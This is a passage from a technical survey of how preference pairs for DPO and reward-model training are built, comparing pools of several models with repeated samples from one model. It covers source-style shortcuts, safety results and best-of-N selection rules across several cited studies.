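For several values of $d$, and assuming that the judge makes no mistakes, this gives:

| A's lead over B | Average gap | A's response wins | Average score of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 50% | 1.56 |
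| 0.5 | 1.20 | 64% | 1.35 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 76% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 92% | 1.05 |

The top row also describes a same-model pair from A, since two samples from one model have the same average. The average gap there is 1.13, more than one standard deviation, so same-model pairs are not always close. If B is one point weaker than A, the average gap between their responses widens to 1.40, about a quarter more, but the chosen responses get worse because B supplies half of the candidates.

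The source of a response also becomes a clue to its label. When A leads by 1, a rule that always picks A's response is right 76% of the time without considering quality. If A tends to open with a compliment and B never does, a reward model can reach the same accuracy just by detecting compliments. In a same-model pair, A wrote both responses, so an opening compliment is a much weaker clue to which one is better.

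Cui and colleagues tried to weaken this link by including several sizes of model from the same family in their pool, so that one style of writing would appear in both good and bad responses. Suppose there are two families, each with a strong model that scores 1 on average and a weak model that scores 0. When the two strong models or the two weak models are compared, each family wins half the time. When a strong model is compared with a weak one from the other family, the strong one wins 76% of the time, but each family has the strong model equally often. Overall, then, a family's style doesn't predict the winner. Including several sizes does not help with habits of a single model, such as longer answers from the largest one.

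Matching the models' overall strength does not fully solve the problem either. In the earlier maths and writing example, both models average 7, but the source still predicts the label within each subject.

The calculation leaves out the main reason for using a pool, because a single score cannot capture differences in how models answer. Two models with the same average score might solve a problem in different ways, one with algebra and the other with a short program. The calculation treats pairs from these two models the same as pairs from a single model, but they cover more of the possible answers, and which model wrote a response does not predict its label. The best addition to a pool is therefore probably a model that is about as good as the others but answers differently.

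### Evidence that the variety helps

Measuring the benefit of a pool would require a controlled comparison between preference pairs from several models and pairs from one. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 report lacks this kind of comparison, and accounts of these pools mostly give reasons for using several models rather than comparative results.

Anthropic makes the most cautious claim about diversity, writing that running several RLHF models at once let it compare them and "(perhaps)" made the data more diverse. Meta gives diversity as a reason for using several models in both Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Alibaba gives it as the reason for varying the temperature in Qwen2.5. Apple calls regularly collecting comparisons from a diverse set of its best models one of the most important lessons of the project. This deserves some weight because Apple was training models with several methods and could see how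 they differed, but Apple does not separate the effect of diversity from that of fresh data or better models.

Cui and colleagues name scale and diversity as the key factors in feedback data. They trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four sets of human preferences. It matched the human preference 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 60.1% for the best competing open model with results on all four. Their model had 13 billion parameters and the competitor had 7 billion, and the training data differed in almost every respect, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the model pool.

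HelpSteer2 took its responses from several models, whereas its predecessor HelpSteer took them all from a single 43-billion-parameter model, so comparing the two datasets gives some indication of the effect of using several models. The standard deviation of the helpfulness ratings, which range from 0 to 4, rose from 0.98 in HelpSteer to 1.27 in HelpSteer2. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 70B as a reward model on each dataset. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, it reached 66.1% with HelpSteer and 88.8% with HelpSteer2.

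Those differences are large, but Nvidia changed much more than the pool. HelpSteer had one annotator per response, while HelpSteer2 had at least three, and Nvidia removed responses on which they disagreed strongly. The prompts changed from business tasks with long documents to mostly ordinary conversations, and the newer models were stronger. Nvidia also began having annotators rate the two responses one after the other, partly so that a much better response would get a much higher score, and this change alone could have widened the spread.

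The list of models in a pool is not enough to predict how far apart the responses will be. HelpSteer3-Preference used the same pool of 17 models throughout, yet comparisons in general, science and coding tasks mostly had a clear winner, while those in languages other than English clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, or that the company whose annotators judged them may have encouraged more cautious verdicts.

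In *TaP*, Jin and colleagues ran DPO on ten fine-tuned models, once with their own dataset and once with each of two existing Chinese ones, and evaluated the results on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark scored by a language model. The strongest model scored 7.17 with their data and 6.92 and 6.79 with the others. With GPT-4o as the judge, their dataset produced the highest scores for all ten models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, one of the existing datasets produced higher scores for two of them. But their dataset was also much larger, with about 262,000 pairs compared with roughly 17,000 and 11,000, and its prompts covered 724 university subjects. Jin and colleagues suspect that the range of subjects is the main reason for the gains, but say the causes are still poorly understood.

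## The model's own responses or those of other models

A policy trained on cross-model pairs can reduce the loss by copying one model's style and avoiding another's, instead of learning what makes a response better. The extent of this depends largely on how strongly the preference label correlates with which model wrote the response. Differences in that correlation explain much of the apparent disagreement about mixing models.

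### How style becomes a shortcut

In the earlier calculation with two models, the source of a response predicted its label 76% of the time. Some developers skip the judge and take every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from the policy, so the source always predicts the label.

Even a slight change of style can lower the DPO loss substantially, because the log-ratio of a response is a sum over all its tokens. Suppose both responses in a pair are 200 tokens long, and training makes each token of the strong model's response about 10% more probable and each token of the policy's own response about 10% less probable, a change of roughly 0.1 in log-probability either way. The log-ratios become +20 and −20, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 4. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.018, and the weight that DPO gives the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.018, a drop of over 96%. If the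 chosen response also refuses a dangerous request that the rejected one answers, the pair will then do little to train the policy to refuse.

### A safety experiment with seven sources

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested how the source of the responses affects safety. They took six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then ran DPO on pairs for 10,000 safety-related prompts, keeping the prompts the same and changing only where the pairs came from:

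- In the self-generated pairs, the model in training wrote several responses, and a reward model picked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected.
- For the peer pool, all six models responded, and the reward model again picked the best and worst.
- The full pool added GPT-4o and four larger open models.
- The human-labelled pairs came unchanged from the original dataset.
- Three fixed pairings always used the model's own response as the rejected one. The chosen response came from GPT-4o, from a larger open model, or from the dataset, where people had preferred it.

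To measure safety, the team gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from a test called AdvBench. GPT-4o rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate is the percentage of answers that received a 5.

| Source of the pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |
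| Full pool | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Peer pool | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
| Human-labelled | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| Larger model chosen, own rejected | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-4o chosen, own rejected | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Human-preferred chosen, own rejected | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |

The three fixed pairings gave the worst results for every model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 16% with self-generated pairs, 30% with the full pool and 56% with GPT-4o's responses as chosen. Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for all six models. They beat the full pool by 10 to 15 points for three models, but by only 2 or 3 points, or two or three requests out of 100, for the other three. The team found the same overall pattern with a second set of prompts, from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

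Wang and colleagues also report a cruder measure that checks answers for stock refusal phrases. On that measure, the full pool did as well as self-generated pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and better for the other five models. The models trained on the full pool may simply have picked up the standard wording of a refusal. In the one example the team prints, neither model complies, but the model trained on the full pool opens with "Sorry, but I can't", while the model trained on its own responses calls the instruction inappropriate for the platform.

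Two observations support the idea of a shortcut. With GPT-4o's responses as chosen, the DPO loss dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps, while with self-generated pairs it declined slowly. The team also trained a linear classifier to separate chosen from rejected responses. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped on the self-generated pairs. Across all the models and datasets, the safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. When the classifier could hardly separate the pairs, safety was also worse, perhaps because they contained little consistent difference in safety.

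The team then looked for the feature behind the shortcut, using the pairs with human-preferred responses as chosen. The attack success rate was 51% with the unchanged pairs, 49% after matching the average length of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after removing formatting marks such as bullets and speaker labels, and 53% after keeping only pairs in which both responses were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these three features therefore explains the harm by itself. The team doesn't report combining all three controls, or trying any of them on the GPT-4o pairs.

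The fixed pairings may also have done poorly because nobody checked whether the chosen response was the safer one. The models had already been through safety training, so their own response may sometimes have been safer. A response that people preferred in the original dataset can also be harmful, since it only had to beat one alternative. Wang and colleagues describe a version in which a reward model re-sorts GPT-4o's responses and the model's own. This would separate the effect of bad labels from that of style, but their table of safety results leaves it out. The table also has no row for the models before DPO, so it can't show whether the fixed pairings made them less safe or just failed to make them safer.

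The comparison between the pools and the self-generated pairs is fairer, because a reward model chose both responses in each case. It also shows the smaller and less consistent difference.

### What happened to general ability

The abstract of *More is Less* states that data from several models improves performance on general tasks, but the paper's tables do not support this. The team repeated the experiment with 10,000 general prompts and tested the models on five standard benchmarks. For each model, the average scores from the seven sources differ by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no type of source consistently scores highest.

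One benchmark, TruthfulQA, does show a difference. It tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and all six models scored 4 to 11 points higher when trained with GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones than when trained on self-generated pairs. However, Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU with the GPT-4o data, compared with 43% with self-generated pairs. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, so they would probably not show an improvement in how well a model writes or explains.

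### Does this apply to checkpoints?

All the pools in this experiment contained separately developed models. A pool of checkpoints from one training run should be much less risky, because the source of a response is harder to recognise.

Choosing models from the same family is not enough to avoid harm. The larger open models also came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, yet using their responses as chosen was about as harmful as using GPT-4o's. They had already completed their own post-training, so they probably wrote quite differently from a small model that had just been fine-tuned. Checkpoints can differ in the same way if one comes from before reinforcement learning and another from after it.

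Nvidia also labelled the Nemotron-4 pairs by quality rather than by source, so no model always supplied the preferred response. The result for fixed pairings therefore has little bearing on Nemotron-4. The result for the pools is more relevant, but the models in them were much more varied than successive versions of one model are likely to be. A developer could check a particular pool with little compute by training the same kind of linear classifier on its pairs before running DPO.

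### Evidence in favour of mixing

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that mixed pairs work best for general helpfulness. They started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open assistant, after fine-tuning but before preference training. For each prompt they collected four responses from this model and four from a pool of other open models. Llama 3.1 70B scored every response from 0 to 9. The team then built datasets that mixed the two sources in different proportions but had the same distribution of score gaps, and ran DPO on each.

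The best mix paired one response from the policy with one from another model and used scores to pick the chosen response. On average, it scored 1.38 points higher than pairs from other models alone and 2.56 points higher than pairs from the policy alone. Pairs from the policy alone therefore did worst here, although they did best for safety in *More is Less*.

In a follow-up experiment, He and colleagues kept the proportions of the best mix but made each response's label depend on its source. The table gives the average score across three benchmarks. The team reports the starting model's scores on these benchmarks separately, and the first row gives their average.

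| Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 16.9 |
| Either source can be chosen | 29.4 |
| Policy's response always chosen | 23.4 |
| Other model's response always chosen | 15.9 |

Each of the last three datasets drew half its responses from the policy and half from other models. When the other model's response was always the chosen one, DPO left the policy slightly worse than before training. The fixed pairings in *More is Less* have the same design, and here the chosen response was the high-scoring one, so wrong labels are an unlikely cause. The team says DPO failed because the policy can learn superficial patterns instead of quality, and because every update lowers the probability of the policy's own way of answering.

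The pool probably helped the successful mix too. The policy's responses scored 6.69 on average, and the unweighted average for the other 16 models was 6.45. Because the sources were so evenly matched, either could often supply the preferred response, so a response's source did little to predict its label. GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter model are far less evenly matched.

He et al. also varied the quality of the two responses. Pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 points gave results 1.29 points better than pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.42 points better than pairs with a gap of 4 or more. With the gaps held constant, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better than those whose chosen response scored 6 or less. Prompts for which even the better response scores 6 or less are probably harder or less clear, so some of that difference may come from the prompts. The ordering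 stayed the same with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge.

When the team added its improvements to a basic recipe one by one, the average score rose by 5.31 points in total. Mixing sources contributed 0.65 of those points, and a simpler way of scoring the responses contributed 1.78.

*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports an earlier, related comparison. The team sampled responses from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate them. In one dataset, all the responses came from other models. In another, which the team called strictly on-policy, one response in each pair came from the policy and the other from the pool. A third combined the two so that every model contributed equally. Including the policy's responses improved the average result over using other models alone. This agrees with He and colleagues about mixed pairs, but the Tülu team did not test a dataset in which the policy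 wrote both responses in each pair.

The final Tülu data contained relatively few pairs with a response from the policy. For prompts reused from fine-tuning, 19,444 pairs had one and 96,911 did not. The team also formed extra pairs from the four responses that UltraFeedback has for each prompt. Going from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs made no difference on average, while adding new prompts helped. A wide pool can produce many pairs per prompt, but most of them may add very little.

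### Learning from two weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took cross-model pairs much further in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They proposed that a policy can improve by learning the difference between two responses, even when it could already write something at least as good as both. They tested this on the same Tülu model that He and colleagues used. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote every chosen response and the 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote every rejected one, and no judge checked the labels.

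On 11 benchmarks, the Tülu model averaged 57.2 before DPO, and the model that wrote the chosen responses averaged 57.5. After DPO, the Tülu model averaged 63.4, compared with 63.0 when trained on the original Tülu 3 data, which was built with much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o ratings. The method also raised OLMo 2 7B's average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the preference data its developers had built for it.

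A smaller experiment shows why this is possible and why a shortcut can be damaging. Geng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on responses with different numbers of bold section headings. The model normally produced 5.9 headings per answer. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. But DPO with three-heading responses as chosen and two-heading responses as rejected raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. DPO had pushed the policy along the difference between the two responses, far past either of them. This is useful when the difference is quality, but when it is the style of a particular model, the policy can end up exaggerating that style.

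This makes the success with the Qwen pairs puzzling at first, since the source always gave away the label. Three differences from the failed pairings probably matter:

- The two Qwen models belong to one family and differ mainly in size, so they share much of their style, and what remains is more likely to be quality.
- Neither model is the policy, so training does not directly push down the policy's own responses.
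- The label was usually right. GPT-4o agreed with the rule that the larger model's response is better in 80.5% of cases.

Geng and colleagues also relabelled the same pairs with GPT-4o's verdicts. This reversed roughly a fifth of the labels, so the preferred response no longer always came from the larger model. The average score was 62.9, compared with 63.4 with the original labels. If learning the larger model's style had been a serious problem, the relabelling should have raised the score.

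The team proves a simple version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary. The weights of such a classifier point in some direction, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of this angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of their (unit-length) directions that are perpendicular to the correct one, which represent their errors. Preferring the better teacher's labels moves the student closer to the correct direction, at least at first, if

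$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r \rangle$$

The left side is the better teacher's lead multiplied by the student's room for improvement. The right side measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. Errors the teachers share cancel out. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so the right side is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of random teacher pairs help the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

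The same condition also covers the case where the student's own answers are the chosen ones. Replacing the better teacher with the student turns it into

$$\alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_r \rangle > \alpha_r(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

so for any weaker teacher with some skill of its own, the pairs help only if it shares some of the student's errors. A smaller model from the same family is a good candidate. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B learned to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter sibling, and its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed it fell to 63.2. He and colleagues likewise found that always choosing the policy's response helped, though much less than letting the scores decide.

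Preference pairs from a stronger and a weaker model do not always improve the policy. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen2.5 models. Results improved as the average quality gap widened to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the policy worse than it was before DPO. In both cases, the chosen and rejected responses became less probable during training. These responses were all much better than what the policy usually wrote, so DPO was probably suppressing good behaviour.

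These results are not directly comparable with those of He and colleagues, who found that wide gaps hurt, because the gap of 0.55 is an average over a whole dataset, while He and colleagues sorted individual pairs on a ten-point scale. The two studies disagree more clearly about the quality of the chosen response. Geng and colleagues found little benefit from improving it beyond the policy's own level, whereas He and colleagues found a large one. The Tülu team also suspected that weak responses limit what a strong model can learn. Its data beat UltraFeedback by 3.3 points for a 70-billion-parameter model but only 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter one, which it attributed to most of UltraFeedback's responses coming from models less capable than the larger policy. Geng and colleagues' main results are for policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so they don't settle the question for a model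 of Nemotron-4's size.

### When fresh responses from the policy help

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that sampling responses from the current policy matters more when the reference policy rarely produces the best responses. The policy then has to change a lot, and fresh samples help it do so. If the reference policy already produces the best responses often, older data works nearly as well.

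They showed this with artificial goals for response length, because these made true quality easy to measure. Training on more recent samples gave better results when the goal was the shortest possible response, which the reference policy seldom wrote, but the age of the samples hardly mattered when the goal was a response of typical length, about 203 tokens. More recent samples helped again with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and more realistic preference data.

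Using fresh samples and learning from rejected responses also had separate benefits. On the length goals far from the reference policy, a version of DPO that kept sampling new pairs from the policy did better than ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. It also did better than reinforcement learning, although Tajwar and colleagues caution that this may not always hold.

These experiments compare recent samples from the policy with older ones, not with responses from an unrelated model, which may contain good answers that the policy would almost never write. They are therefore most useful for deciding how often to regenerate data and judging how much is lost by using an older checkpoint.

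One observation by Tajwar and colleagues does favour cross-model pairs. When a small model was trained on pairs sampled from the same reference policy, the probabilities of both responses fell. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on pairs from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the probability of the chosen response rose and that of the rejected one fell. They suggest that it is easier to raise the probability of one response and lower that of the other when the two are more distinct. The two experiments also used different models and datasets, so the source of the pairs may not be the only reason for the difference.

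### Where the findings really conflict

The evidence is consistently against building pairs in which the chosen response always comes from a stronger model and the rejected one from the policy itself. This design did badly for safety in six models and for general helpfulness in a seventh. The Qwen pairs succeeded, but they don't contradict this finding because the policy wrote neither response.

The remaining conflict is that pairs written entirely by the policy were best for safety but worst for helpfulness. The two goals may need different data. A model that has already had safety training can usually refuse a harmful request, so its own samples probably include good refusals, and DPO only has to make them more common. A better explanation or a cleverer solution may be missing from its samples, but another model can provide one.

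The experiments also selected pairs differently. Wang and colleagues always took the best and worst of several responses, while He and colleagues gave every mix the same distribution of score gaps. Self-generated pairs may need the wider contrast between best and worst responses to be useful. None of these experiments measured safety and helpfulness on the same set of models with the same pairs, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

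For a developer who wants the variety of a pool of models, the safest approach is probably to have a judge label every pair and then count how often each source wins. Suppose model A's response beats model B's in 7,600 of 10,000 comparisons. Keeping all 2,400 of B's wins and a random 2,400 of A's leaves 4,800 pairs in which the source no longer predicts the label overall. If A wins 95% of the time, only 1,000 pairs remain, so picking models of similar strength from the start wastes far fewer comparisons.

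## Building pairs from many samples of one strong model

When one model writes both responses in a pair, the source of a response no longer gives away its label. The developer instead has to decide which of the model's responses to compare. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Draw N responses to a prompt from one model, at a temperature high enough to make them differ.
2. Have a judge score every response.
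3. Pick one response as chosen and another as rejected according to a fixed rule.
4. Discard the pair if it fails a filter, for example because the two scores are too close.

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two open Japanese models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. For each prompt, the team drew four responses from the fine-tuned model at a temperature of 1. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and the team paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. If several responses tied for the lowest score, the team used up to two of them as rejected responses.

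The team kept a pair only if the better response scored at least 7 and led by at least 2 points. It also discarded pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the models would not simply learn to write longer answers. For safety prompts, it used a separate five-point scale and a looser filter.

Each model learned from pairs of its own responses, 154,561 for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. The judge had also written most of the answers used for fine-tuning, so it may have given some responses higher scores partly because they resembled its own. The team reports post-training results only for the finished models, so it is impossible to tell how much this way of choosing pairs contributed.

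The same rule works with a pool of models. According to the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), the AI company 01.AI generated responses with checkpoints from different phases of fine-tuning and had people score the responses. It then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones to train a reward model, leaving out pairs with similar scores.

### Four rules for choosing the pair

LLM-jp-4 uses the best-versus-worst rule, which gives the widest gap the samples allow. Best-versus-random pairs the top response with any of the others, so the gap can be wide or tiny.

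For problems with a known answer, a developer can pair a correct response with an incorrect one, as Nvidia did with 32 solutions per problem for Nemotron 3 Nano. The samples must then include at least one of each. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

When the model solves a problem half the time, four samples produce a usable pair, with one correct and one incorrect solution, in 88% of cases. When it succeeds 95% of the time, four samples produce one in only 19% of cases, and 32 samples in 81%. The developer therefore needs many samples from a strong model to get a mistake. The developer can also choose which mistake to use. For maths problems from GSM8K, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, paired a random correct solution with the highest-scoring incorrect one, to compare a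 right answer with a plausible wrong one.

The fourth rule keeps every pair whose score gap exceeds a cutoff. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, drew 16 responses per prompt, which form 120 possible pairs, and kept a pair with scores $r_i$ and $r_j$ if

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\right) > \eta$$

Equivalently, the gap must be larger than $\tau \ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, which is 1.73 for $\tau = 1$ and $\eta = 0.85$.

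Under this rule, some prompts contribute far more pairs than others. If a prompt's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, about 26 of its 120 pairs pass the cutoff of 1.73. With a standard deviation of 0.5, fewer than 2 do. The policy therefore trains mostly on prompts where its responses' scores vary a lot, whereas best-versus-worst selection takes one pair from every prompt.

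Khaki and colleagues compared the rules on Llama 2 7B, using about 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Their AlpacaEval figures come from 300 questions in the original version of the test, which used a much weaker baseline than AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Pairs used for DPO | Number of pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Original pairs from the dataset | 10,300 | 5.26 | 65.3% |
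| Best-versus-random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0% |
| Best-versus-worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| All pairs with a gap above 2.20 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| All pairs with a gap above 1.73 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| All pairs with a gap above 1.39 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |

Training on pairs built from the policy's own responses gave a higher AlpacaEval win rate than training on the dataset's original pairs under every rule. The differences between the rules are less certain, since each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The team also tried $\tau = 0.8$ and $\eta = 0.85$, which gives almost the same cutoff as the last row and produced 63,796 pairs. The resulting model scored 5.31 on MT-Bench and 77.3% on AlpacaEval, so the AlpacaEval win rates of two runs on nearly identical data differed by more than 2 points.

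The lowest cutoff probably beat best-versus-worst on AlpacaEval here, but with prompts from another dataset and the same reward model, lowering the cutoff from 1.73 to 1.39 reduced the win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%. Khaki and colleagues suggest that too many close pairs can keep DPO from converging.

### How much a larger N helps

If a model's scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, it is possible to calculate how good the best of N responses will be. Measured in standard deviations above the mean, its expected score is

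$$E_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, N \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{N-1}\, dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of the normal distribution, and $\Phi(z)^{N-1}$ is the chance that all the other responses score below $z$. On average, the worst response is as far below the mean as the best is above it, so the average gap between them is $2E_N$. The responses other than the best average slightly below the mean, so the average gap between the best response and a random other one is $\frac{N}{N-1}E_N$.

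| Samples (N) | Best response above the mean | Gap, best-versus-random | Gap, best-versus-worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.45 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.71 | 3.08 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.88 | 3.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.53 | 5.02 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5.49 |

The compute needed for generation is proportional to the number of samples, N, but the quality of the best response grows much more slowly. Going from 5 to 10 samples raises the best score by 0.38 standard deviations, or about 0.075 per extra response, while going from 10 to 100 raises it by another 0.97, or about 0.011 per extra response.

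Best-versus-worst pairs also become easier to tell apart as N grows. If one standard deviation equals one unit of reward in the Bradley-Terry model, the better response would win 76% of the time at a gap of 1.13 standard deviations, 91% at 2.33 and over 99% at 5.02.

Sampling a strong model repeatedly produces hard pairs only if the developer chooses responses that are close in quality. This condition matters for Nvidia's claim that repeated samples from its best model made the training examples more challenging. Even with five samples from one model, the best and worst responses are 2.33 standard deviations apart on average. That is more than the 2.10 average in the earlier calculation with two models, where one led the other by two standard deviations. The best two of five samples are 0.67 apart on average, though a judge is also more likely to mislabel such a pair.

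### Why best-versus-worst stops improving

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether more samples make better training pairs in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They used two versions each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B: one they had fine-tuned and the developer's instruct version. The models responded to prompts from UltraFeedback, a reward model scored the responses, and the team ran DPO on pairs of the best and worst responses.

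For the instruct version of Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 23.8% before DPO. It rose to 31.9% with two samples per prompt and 45.2% with five. It reached 46.9% with 20 samples, but fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The other three models didn't improve steadily either.

To find out which responses make good pairs, the team drew 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores. It then picked seven responses per prompt: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. Seven responses allow 21 pairings. The team built a dataset from each pairing and trained all four models on each dataset, producing 84 trained models.

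A chosen response near $\mu + 2\sigma$ and a rejected one near $\mu - 2\sigma$ worked best in most cases. With this pairing, the instruct version of Llama 3 8B reached 48.2%. The team repeated part of the experiment on that model with 400 samples per prompt, with these length-controlled win rates:

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest of 400 | Chosen: near $\mu + 2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |
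| Near $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Near $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Near $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Near $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Near $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4% | – |

In the table, when the chosen response was the highest-scoring of 400, any rejected response from $\mu - 2\sigma$ up to the mean gave almost the same result. This supports a looser conclusion than that of Xiao and colleagues, who call a rejected response at $\mu - 2\sigma$ crucial for the best results. Results were clearly worse when the rejected response was the lowest-scoring one or was nearly as good as the chosen one. Even the pairs with the closest scores left the model better than it was before DPO.

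The sharp drop at the lowest response is harder to explain. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of 400 is about three standard deviations below the mean, only one further than the response at $\mu - 2\sigma$. Yet using it as the rejected response lowered the win rate by 7 to 11 points. Some of the lowest responses may have obvious faults, such as ending early or repeating themselves. Pairs with these responses would teach the policy to avoid faults it rarely has.

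Best-versus-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets for which Xiao and colleagues recorded it, but not the best model. They attribute this to overfitting, arguing that the gap in reward between the two responses becomes so large that almost no loss is left to reduce. This explanation is incomplete because the DPO loss depends on the policy's log-ratios, not on the reward model's scores. It holds only if responses with very different scores are also easy for the policy to distinguish, which is plausible but not certain.

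The team also tried choosing rejected responses near $\mu - 3\sigma$ and $\mu - 4\sigma$ from 200 samples, and found no real difference from using the lowest-scoring response. This adds little evidence, because the lowest of 200 scores is on average 2.75 standard deviations below the mean, so the response closest to either target would usually be the lowest-scoring one.

As a practical remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose choosing the best of all N responses and rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random ones. They describe this as a substitute for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but by the calculation above, the lowest of five is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, which is closer to $\mu - \sigma$. The method still worked, as expected from the table. Results improved between 5 and 200 samples for all four models, apart from a slight drop between 100 and 200 for the instruct version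 of Llama 3 8B.

The gains are modest for the amount of computation. With 60,000 prompts, going from 5 samples per prompt to 200 requires generating 12 million responses instead of 300,000. The table compares the team's best-of-400 model, trained with rejected responses near $\mu - 2\sigma$, with several alternatives. The five-sample results in the last two rows come from earlier work by Meng and colleagues. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy.

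| Method | Samples | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, plain | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, rejected near $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 400 | 49.1% | 50.2% | 37.3% |
| DPO, best-versus-worst | 400 | 42.0% | 42.0% | 34.5% |
| DPO, best-versus-worst (Meng) | 5 | 48.2% | 47.5% | 35.2% |
| SimPO, best-versus-worst (Meng) | 5 | 53.7% | 47.5% | 36.5% |

Using 80 times as many samples raised the length-controlled win rate by only 0.9 points over Meng and colleagues' DPO model, and by 3.9 points over the team's own five-sample model, which scored 45.2%. Changing the loss to SimPO raised the win rate by more than either amount. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the policies trained with the remedy did better than the original model, but 200 samples gave no consistent advantage over five.

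### Using the extremes to train reward models

Best-versus-worst pairs with a large N have done better in training reward models. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained a first judge on half of a human preference dataset. For each prompt in the other half, they drew 64 responses from the policy and used this judge in a tournament to pick the best and the worst. They then trained a new reward model on equal parts human pairs and these synthetic pairs.

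The new model's accuracy on human comparisons rose by up to about 2.3%. Pace and colleagues cite earlier work in which doubling the human data added only about 1%. In their own experiments, the synthetic pairs helped at least as much as the same number of additional human pairs. One likely reason is that the synthetic pairs consisted of the policy's own responses, which are the kind a reward model has to score.

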